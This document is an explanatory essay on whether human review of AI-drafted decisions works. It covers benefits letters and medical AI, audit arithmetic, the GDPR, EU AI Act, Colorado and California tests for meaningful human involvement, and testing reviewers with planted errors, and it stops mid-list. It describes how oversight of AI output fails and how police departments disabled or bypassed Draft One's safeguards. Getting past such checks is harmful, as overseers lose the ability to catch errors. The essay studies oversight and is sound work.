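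The results behind the average differed depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. People who were better than the AI improved further with its help, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This fits the break-even condition, since a person who is less accurate than the model will often be wrong when they overrule it. The experiments predate current language models, which have overtaken people on many more tasks, so cases where the AI is better alone are now more common.

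In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used the meta-analysis to argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians with AI in some parts of medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The Everett trial fits this pattern, since physicians with GPT-4 scored below the model alone. Emanuel and his colleagues blame people's reluctance to follow an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and the loss of skill among those who rely on one. Two of the four have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

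Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch an AI system's errors, but clinicians often lack the time and training to do so, and often no suitable clinician is available. Price gave Michigan Law the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, which makes it useless to a clinic without one.

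According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price proposes that, in the long term, regulators test medical AI on the assumption that no expert will be checking its work. Experts would then audit random samples of that work once the AI was in use. Until such systems exist, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited task and the support they need to do it.

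### What a reviewer may still be needed for

The break-even condition treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true. If a corrected error would have done *k* times as much harm as an error the reviewer adds, review is worthwhile when

*kec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

In the harmful example, the reviewer corrected three drafts and spoiled 9.9, so review still does more good than harm if each corrected error is more than 3.3 times as bad as each added one. This could easily be true if reviewers mostly catch wrongful refusals and mostly introduce mistakes of a few dollars. The reverse is also possible, so the office needs to check which errors its reviewers catch and which they add.

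Someone has to answer for the decision, but that doesn't mean the same person should approve every draft. A household that loses its food assistance needs a person who can explain why, listen to facts that were missing from the file and correct the mistake. Price notes that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. A caseworker who has enough time for each explanation and appeal can be accountable in a way that a reviewer with three minutes per draft can't.

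Routine reviewers are an unreliable way to detect that a model has gotten worse, for instance after a change in the benefits rules. In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, even though its accuracy fell to zero.

A random audit would probably do better. Suppose the model's error rate is normally 1%, an expert examines 100 random drafts a week thoroughly enough to find every error, and the office investigates whenever the expert finds four or more. The chance of a false alarm in a normal week is about 2%. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the audit has a 74% chance of triggering an investigation in the first week and about a 93% chance within two. At 15 minutes per draft, the audit takes 25 hours a week, less than a third of the time needed to skim all 1,000 drafts for five minutes each.

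The most serious objection is that many of the model-alone scores come from tidy test cases. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. In one test they cite, a Microsoft AI system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A written test case also contains the facts needed to solve it, but a real benefits file may lack a crucial invoice, and an experienced caseworker may know to phone the household for it.

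Models can also do well in one place and badly in another. Price describes an algorithm that accurately detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings. Price doesn't conclude that clinicians would have caught the failure. The remedy is to test the model on local cases, including incomplete ones, before deciding how much review it needs. Until then, a low error rate measured elsewhere is a weak reason for an office to remove its reviewers.

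### Giving reviewers less to read

A capped queue limits how many drafts a reviewer can approve in a day. At five minutes a draft and five hours of review a day, the limit would be 60. The software then stops offering drafts, so the surplus becomes a visible backlog instead of leading to shorter reviews. Managers have to hire more people, narrow what needs review, or openly let some drafts go out unread. A cap can't make anyone read carefully, but it would have kept any medical director from rejecting 121,000 claims in two months. The office would also have to drop any scorecard that rewards volume.

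Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline. Few offices could spare the time for that much rest, but switching between review and other work might help in the same way. The breast screening trial suggests that skilled readers may not need such breaks. Breaks are easy enough to try, though they do nothing about rare errors or an impossible workload.

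**Reading fewer cases thoroughly.** With 50 hours a week, reviewers can spend three minutes on each of 1,000 drafts, or five minutes on each of 600 chosen at random and leave the other 400 unread. The second plan catches more errors only if the extra two minutes raise the catch rate by more than two thirds. If reviewers catch 30% of wrong drafts in three minutes, they need to catch more than 50% in five. That is plausible if the extra time lets them open the pay slips, but unlikely if they miss errors because they don't know the rules. Because the 600 are chosen at random, reviewers can also use the errors they find to estimate roughly how many are in the other 400.

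**Sending only some cases to people.** An office can do better than random selection if it can tell which drafts are likely to be wrong. Suppose the model marks 200 of 1,000 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 48 of the 80 wrong ones. Nearly a quarter of the drafts in the reviewers' queue are now wrong, up from 8%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers also have 15 minutes for each. If they catch 70% of the wrong drafts, they correct about 34, compared with 24 if they had given all 1,000 drafts three minutes and caught 30%. (Planted errors, a remedy covered in a later section, raise the share of wrong drafts in another way.)

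The gain depends on how well the model's marks pick out the wrong drafts. If the marks were no better than chance, the 200 marked drafts would contain only 16 errors, and the reviewers would correct 11. Reviewing only the marked fifth beats quickly reading every draft if that fifth contains at least 35 of the 80 wrong drafts. A model that misapplies a rule may give high confidence every time, and none of those drafts would reach a person.

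Selecting by stakes avoids that weakness, because ordinary software can send every refusal or reduction to a caseworker, whatever the model's confidence. Health insurers seem more cautious about automating refusals than approvals. In a 2025 survey cited by the Kansas Legislative Research Department, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, while 12% were using or exploring it to deny them. But selecting by stakes misses awards that are too low, because they look like approvals on the screen.

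Selective review also changes the work left for people. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, while they lose the practice that kept their judgment sharp. The paper does not test this argument. An office could guard against this loss of practice by mixing some randomly chosen routine claims into each caseworker's queue, which would also provide the audit of unread drafts. Those claims take time to review and make wrong drafts rarer in the queue again, so their number should probably stay small.

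In the example, the 800 drafts that nobody reads still contain 32 errors. For those households, the model makes the decision instead of advising a caseworker. The office may have good reasons to allow that, but it shouldn't put a caseworker's name on the letters as if a person had reviewed them.

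## What the law counts as real human review

An office that puts a caseworker's name on a letter nobody has read may also be breaking the law. Several laws impose duties when software makes a decision, and lighter duties or none when a person was meaningfully involved. A refused household's right to an explanation, a correction or a fresh look at its claim can therefore depend on whether the review was real.

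### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, but requires safeguards for these, such as a right to human intervention.

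Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a caseworker's only involvement is a token gesture, such as one click to approve it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees the model's proposed refusal but not the pay slips would fail this test.

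In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a score that one company calculates and another uses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency would escape the rule and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

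The ruling matters to any office that buys assessments from a supplier. If caseworkers nearly always refuse a claim when the supplier's model recommends refusal, the recommendation may itself count as the decision. But the court did not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the model influenced the caseworkers. For example, if the model is right on 92% of claims, caseworkers working alone are right on 90%, and their errors are independent, both are right on about 83% of claims. They would therefore agree at least that often without any influence. Showing influence requires knowing what the caseworkers would have decided without the model, and a later section explains how to measure that.

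### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefits.

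Where the model sits can affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems that only improve the result of work a person has already completed, which is close to what a second opinion does. It also exempts some that detect departures from past patterns of decisions, as certain flags do. But no system that profiles people is exempt, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. A model that works out a household's entitlement from its wages and rent very probably does that, so a benefits office should not rely on an exemption.

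### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. The new law, in force since February 2026, also now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as the health information in many benefit claims.

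The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considers human involvement meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the system's result does not meet that standard. When the regulator examined automated recruitment tools, most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated ones.

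### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, makes the organisation prove that its reviewer was independent. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If the software is covered, a person who gets an adverse decision is entitled to a plain description of the software's role within 30 days. They can also have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, get a meaningful human review. These duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", so they clearly apply to an insurer, but it is less clear how far they apply to a state agency that runs its own benefits programme.

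The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision, Rule 6.2, which presumes that a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. If a caseworker saw "award $412" before settling a claim, the state would presume that the figure materially influenced the settlement.

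The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output. That person must also have had expertise in the subject and the time and authority to conduct their own review. A decision that contradicts the output also counts as evidence.

Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it with.

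The requirement to allow enough time could cause the most trouble for a busy office. If its own figures show that an income check takes five minutes, a log of 90-second approvals is evidence against the office. Counting disagreement with the model as evidence of real review also gives offices an incentive to encourage caseworkers to overrule it now and then to build up a record. That would raise the wrong-override rate and wouldn't show whether caseworkers had properly reviewed the claims where they agreed with the model.

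The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two options in August. Under the first, an independent judgment that the decision-maker had recorded before the output became available would count as evidence that the output had not influenced the decision. The second focused on the decision-maker's analysis, authority and understanding of the subject. The evidence that Staney lists from the adopted rules is closer to the second option and does not include a judgment recorded beforehand. Such a record would still help an office prove that a caseworker had analysed the file independently.

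Business groups wanted the state to give more weight to the powers a reviewer holds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* suggested indicators such as authority to review relevant information, consider additional factors and reject a recommendation. But a reviewer can have this authority without using it, and Cigna's doctors could have had all of it while signing denials in bulk.

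Colorado has a separate test for the review that a person can request after an adverse decision. The Act requires a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output and its limitations, and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the organisation has 45 days to finish the review and that AI "may not assist" in it. The ban on AI assistance keeps a new draft from anchoring the reviewer, although the reviewer will presumably still know the original decision.

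A refused person may learn little about the first review from the notice they receive. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required a description of the human reviewer's role. Its sample notice for a scholarship applicant says only that a reviewer "verified the outcome of the decision", so the applicant could not tell whether the reviewer had opened the bank statements. But the draft also required notices to be accurate, so an organisation would be taking a legal risk if it wrote "verified" when the reviewer had approved the decision without reading the file.

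It is uncertain how soon any of this will be enforced. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. The state has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the Chamber before the rules were adopted, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement and that the state had not defined such violations.

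### California's definition

California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover software only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it against anything else relevant to the case, and be free to reach a different result.

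A business that meets all three conditions doesn't have to give people the notices, or the choice between an opt-out and a human appeal, that the rules otherwise require. This gives businesses a strong reason to describe their reviewers as involved. The rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and they don't cover decisions about public benefits. They could cover a large employer or lender, but not a benefits office.

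### The tests compared

The table gives the core of each test, to which official guidance may add.

| Test | Authority to change the result | Competence | Time | Other information consulted | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | Yes | Not specified | All relevant data | A record of how far people were involved and at what stage |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, including to reverse the output | Competence and training | Not specified, beyond "necessary support" | Not specified | No proof for each decision |
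| Britain | Yes, before the decision applies | Yes | Not specified | Enough to judge whether the output was appropriate | No fixed list |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Yes, to conduct their own review | Expertise in the subject | The time reasonably necessary | Substantial information other than the output | The organisation must produce it |
| Colorado, review on request | Yes, to approve, modify or override | Training | No minimum, but a 45-day deadline | Relevant primary evidence | Records kept for three years |
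| California | Yes | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Not specified | Any other relevant information | No fixed list |

An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training course. Proving that the reviewer consulted other information is harder, because it requires a record of what they opened and considered on each claim.

Draft-then-approve would be the hardest workflow to defend as real human review, because an approval log is no evidence that the caseworker reviewed the claim independently. The office would need to record which documents the caseworker opened and how long they spent on them, and even those records would not prove that the caseworker had thought about the claim independently.

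Colorado exempts tools that a person uses "solely" to summarise, draft or present information for human review. A draft decision letter containing "award $412" also recommends an outcome, which weakens a supplier's argument that the exemption covers the model that wrote it. The argument is much stronger if the model writes the letter after the caseworker has chosen the award, since the Act also excludes the communication of decisions. A model that leaves the award blank is less certain to qualify, because the August proposal treated any opinion or characterisation as an inference that could trigger the presumption. Describing a household's account of its income as "inconsistent" in a summary might be enough to trigger it.

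**A second opinion** leaves the best record, but Colorado's presumption still applies because the caseworker sees the model's answer before giving a final one. If the caseworker keeps their first answer, the office has strong evidence of independence. If they switch to the model's answer, the office should also record what in the file justified the change.

When the model is an **independent second reader**, the caseworker never sees its answer, so it is easy to rule out any influence on the caseworker's judgment. The legal weak point is the arbiter who settles disagreements between them. An arbiter who picks the model's answer without opening the documents has not reviewed the claim, and an automatic rule that always prefers the model's answer would leave disputed decisions to the model.

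**Flagging-only** should most easily count as real human review, at least for claims where the model raises no flag and a caseworker has done the whole assessment. A flag that only points out a mistyped wage also leaves the decision with the caseworker, but one that proposes a refusal is a recommendation. This changes if flags determine which of the model's own drafts a person reads. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 drafts went out unread. Under the GDPR, those would be solely automated decisions, and a public office would normally need a law authorising them.

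### Green's criticism

These tests assume that a person with enough authority, knowledge and time can oversee a model. Ben Green (2022) disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 such policies. He found that people generally can't do what the policies ask. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed tools by making them look safe, and shift the blame for failures from agencies and suppliers to the staff who use the tools.

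Much of the evidence since then supports the first part of the argument. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered the physicians' scores despite their training, so the EU AI Act's duty to help people remain aware of automation bias is a weak answer. The British recruitment findings fit the point about legitimacy, since employers relied on the presence of a human who had little effect in practice. But the criticism is more persuasive about asking someone to approve finished output than about every form of oversight, because deciding before seeing the advice has sometimes helped people resist bad advice.

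Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the tool. One objection is that this sets a higher standard for software than for the staff it assists. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that people do not always make decisions better or more transparently than algorithms. An agency could answer the objection by comparing error rates with and without the tool, which would hold the existing process to the same standard.

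The newer rules address only part of Green's criticism. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies covered by the EU AI Act will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight, but the Act does not require them to show that reviewers catch errors. Colorado's presumption goes further by making the organisation produce evidence about the actual review. A reviewer could still pass all of these tests by opening every document and taking the full five minutes, even while missing most of the wrong drafts. To find out whether this was happening, an office would have to measure the catch rate itself, for instance by planting errors.

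## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors let an office measure its reviewers' catch rate directly, because it knows which drafts are wrong. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends this kind of test to any executive who counts human oversight as a safeguard, arguing that an untested review step is no more than a signature.

The test starts with mistakes the model has made, which the office can find in appeals, random audits and caseworkers' daily corrections. It also needs mistakes that caseworkers missed, because a test built only from the ones they corrected would be too easy.

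Next, someone builds matched cases from closed claims with correct letters. For each claim, they change the household's identity and make a second copy of the letter with one mistake of the kind the model makes. A senior caseworker should confirm that the file contains the evidence needed to spot the mistake. Half of the caseworkers get the faulty copy and half get the correct one. If 60% of them change the award in the faulty copy and 5% change it in the correct one, the mistake explains the difference. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) built similar drafts to test an AI reviewer. Each reported three companies' quarterly results and contained either no error or a single wrong figure, such as one with transposed digits or one from another company.

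The test cases then go into the normal queue, with nothing to distinguish them. Staff should know that the office runs tests, but not which drafts are tests. In an office that handles 1,000 drafts a week, reviewing 20 faulty letters and 20 correct ones at five minutes each would take a little over three hours.

When a caseworker approves a test case, the software holds the letter and the payment. The office scores whether the caseworker noticed the planted mistake and whether they repaired it. Other edits don't count, because the physicians who reviewed patient messages often edited a draft but left its error in. The office then tells the caseworker which claim was a test and shows them the mistake and the document that exposes it.

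### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used a test like this since about 2000, when the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing *threat image projection*. In this system, baggage scanners randomly display images of guns and other weapons that aren't there. Officials hoped it would make security staff more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

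The scanner adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife (a "projected threat") to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was projected. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners are also told when they miss a projected threat. EU rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate, the share of projected threats they detect, falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

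The best evidence on what these scores mean comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. A score one standard deviation higher on projected images was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test. If an average screener found 79% of the items, a screener with that higher score would find about 85%. However, screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so the scores overstated how well they detected real threats.

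Individual scores were also imprecise. A screener needed about 100 projected images before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. The number rose as average scores improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

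Screeners may have improved because they became more skilled or because they came to recognise the planted images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them a year. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that planted threats make people better at finding real ones. The scores are more useful for tracking performance under different conditions. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study that used them to show that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

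Airport screeners examine the bag itself, while a caseworker reviewing a draft starts from a model's conclusion. The airport hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how many errors caseworkers would catch, but an office that plants errors will face the same measurement problems.

### Squirrels in police reports

Axon, an American maker of police equipment, sells software called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into the draft. One example mentions a spy network made up of highly trained squirrels, and another says that a suspect's fate was decided by rock-paper-scissors. Officers can't submit the report or copy the text until they have removed these sentences.

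An obvious planted error, such as a mention of a squirrel, makes it harder to submit a report that nobody has looked at, but an officer can find it by skimming, without comparing the report with the footage. Subtle errors are easier to miss. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions of videos. Most restored an instruction that was conspicuously missing from one description, but only one of 13 corrected an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn.

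The setting doesn't produce a catch rate either. The software refuses any report that still contains a planted sentence, so submitted reports look the same whether the officer spotted the sentence at once or only after a refusal. The audit entries that Axon lists show who requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings, but not how officers dealt with the planted errors. Departments can now keep the model's original draft, but the stored version omits those errors. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) also describes a process for comparing drafts with submitted reports, which shows what officers changed but not what they missed. Logging whether officers had deleted the planted sentences before they first tried to submit would be more informative.

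Many departments don't seem to want the setting. Stanley's *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies said they wouldn't use it. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes departments as reluctant more generally to keep Draft One's protections on.

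### How many errors to plant

Suppose caseworkers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors, luck has a large influence on the result. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with it. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. With *c* as the observed catch rate, *n* as the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96, it is

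(*c* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If caseworkers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The office can't tell from this whether they catch most errors or well under half.

Caseworkers who catch all 30 planted errors may still have a true miss rate of about 10%, because people who miss one error in ten have a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. As a rule of thumb, after *n* catches and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1%, the office would need about 300 catches without a miss.

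Comparing two arrangements takes more errors still. Suppose an office wants to know whether caseworkers catch more of the model's mistakes when it gives a second opinion than when it writes a draft. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors in each arrangement is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

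where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two catch rates.

| Catch rate with drafts | Catch rate with second opinions | Planted errors needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 29 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 60% | 70% | 354 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,468 |

With 20 planted errors a week, split between the two arrangements, the office could detect a 20-point difference in about eight weeks and a 10-point difference in about 35. The formula also assumes that every catch is independent, but ten results from one caseworker provide less information than one result from each of ten caseworkers. An office with few reviewers will therefore need more planted errors and should have each reviewer work in both arrangements.

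These numbers are a good reason not to rank individuals. If five caseworkers share 20 planted errors a week, each gets four and would take about six months to reach 100, the number that allowed only a rough comparison at the airport.

### What to plant

A false fact contradicts a document, such as when the letter lists wages of $1,840 but the pay slip lists $1,480. An omission leaves out something the file supports, such as childcare costs. In a third kind of error, the facts are right but the conclusion is wrong. For example, the letter might list the correct income and household size but refuse the claim because the model counted a one-off payment as monthly income.

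Omissions need particular attention. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A human reviewer who checks only the sentences on the page will also have difficulty noticing what is missing.

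The mix of planted errors affects the overall catch rate. Suppose caseworkers caught nine of ten planted false facts and three of ten planted omissions, for an overall catch rate of 60%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented content and 3.45% contained omissions. If a benefits model's errors had the same mix, about 70% would be omissions, and the expected catch rate on real errors would be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30%, or 48%. The office should report a catch rate for each kind of error and weight them by how common each kind is in its own audits.

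The office can also look for errors that tend to survive review by comparing the drafts its reviewers used with those they discarded. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The drafts clinicians used had fewer errors than those they discarded (0.27 per draft against 0.69). But some subtle errors, such as failing to send an urgent case for further care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Clinicians had used only 132 drafts, so these small differences may be due to chance.

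Errors that favour one group are hard to see in a single letter. A request for extra proof of rent may look like ordinary caution unless the reviewer knows that the model includes it mostly in letters to applicants with foreign names. To test for this, the office can plant the same unjustified request in two files that differ only in the applicant's name, and show them to different caseworkers. If caseworkers remove the request more often for one name than for the other, their review adds to the unfairness instead of correcting it.

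### Telling good judgment from suspicion

A test with only faulty drafts would reward a caseworker who objects to everything, so the queue also needs correct drafts that look wrong, such as an unusually high award to a household that qualifies for a rarely used deduction. Litvak did not measure how often the AI reviewers objected to correct passages, and Buser and colleagues had no usable data on screeners' false alarms. Without those figures, a high score could come from skill at finding errors or from a tendency to object.

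Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong drafts from correct ones. *Response bias* is how ready they are to object, whatever the draft. Both come from the catch rate *c* and the wrong-override rate *o*. The function *Z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

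sensitivity = *Z*(*c*) − *Z*(*o*)

response bias = −(*Z*(*c*) + *Z*(*o*)) / 2

A positive bias means that the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative one means that they object readily. Here are two imaginary caseworkers:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 60% |
| Unusual but correct drafts wrongly changed | 30% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| Response bias | −0.16 | 0.70 |

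Ana catches more errors, but Ben is better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. If Ana became cautious enough to change only 5% of the correct drafts, the theory predicts that Ana would catch about 39% of the errors, well below Ben's 60%. Ana probably needs to learn more about the rules behind unusual awards. Ben could catch more errors just by objecting more readily, which may be worthwhile for refusals, where a missed error does the most harm.

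Neither measure is precise with only 20 faulty and 20 correct drafts. *Z* also has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so analysts usually add half a case to each count and one to each total. With that adjustment, a caseworker who changes every draft gets a sensitivity of zero. The 30% and 5% come from drafts chosen to look suspicious, so the office shouldn't use them as the wrong-override rate for its whole queue.

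### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats. The screeners judged 34% to look artificial or to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had another 83 screeners search the same images and estimated that without the visual flaws, the share of projected threats missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags had a larger effect, lowering detection by about ten percentage points.

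An office should worry more about planting easy errors than about planting slightly artificial ones. It can keep the model's wording, replace any error that nearly everyone catches, and ask caseworkers after each round to guess which drafts were tests. If they guess no better than chance, recognizing the tests probably isn't inflating their catch rate.

Planted errors may also damage trust, because caseworkers can feel their managers are trying to trick them. The best response is to announce the programme beforehand, let staff help design it, and use the results to judge the workflow instead of the person. If caseworkers miss most omissions, for example, the office could add a checklist or allow more time. Individual results would go only to the caseworker, as feedback. This won't satisfy everyone. The airport studies didn't measure how the tests affect screeners' trust in their employers.

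A more serious danger is that a planted error could reach a household. A realistic mistake would do more harm than an absurd one, such as a sentence about squirrels, because nobody who saw it later would recognise it as a test. The office can hold the letter after approval, but software safeguards can fail. The digital rights group EFF found that a bug in Draft One had, at least three times, let officers bypass its safeguards against submitting unread reports. The office should therefore plant errors only in claims from invented households, with identification numbers that the payment system rejects. Then, if the hold failed, the letter would have no real recipient and no money would be paid. Someone should account for every test case at the end of each day.

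The last objection is that planted errors resemble mistakes the office already knows about. A model may start misreading a new rule in a way nobody has thought to plant, and a high catch rate on old errors would not reveal it. The office therefore also needs random audits of approved drafts, in which an expert works out the award from the original documents. It can then plant each new kind of mistake found in the audits. Buser and colleagues similarly recommend that airports keep running covert tests, partly because screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no projected threat. After a model update, the office should audit more drafts for a while, since the new version may make different mistakes from the ones the office has been planting.

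## Measuring how far the model's advice moves the decision

Planted errors test reviewers only on drafts that are clearly wrong, but many claims also involve a choice that the rules leave open. Suppose a self-employed applicant's earnings vary, and the caseworker may average them over three months, which gives an award of $412, or twelve, which gives $350. Both are defensible, so there is no mistake to catch. But if the household gets $412 only because the model recommended three months, the model has made the choice. On claims like this, a caseworker's judgment is independent if the result doesn't depend on which option the model recommended.

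### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks itself, for instance by writing and running code. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to work out whether one thing caused another.

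The analysts spent about an hour on a task with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. Along the way they faced four choices, each with two defensible options:

- measuring crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
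- comparing farms' output after adjusting for their differences, or comparing how their output changed over time
- covering all the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the service
- giving more weight to farms that produce more, or counting every farm equally

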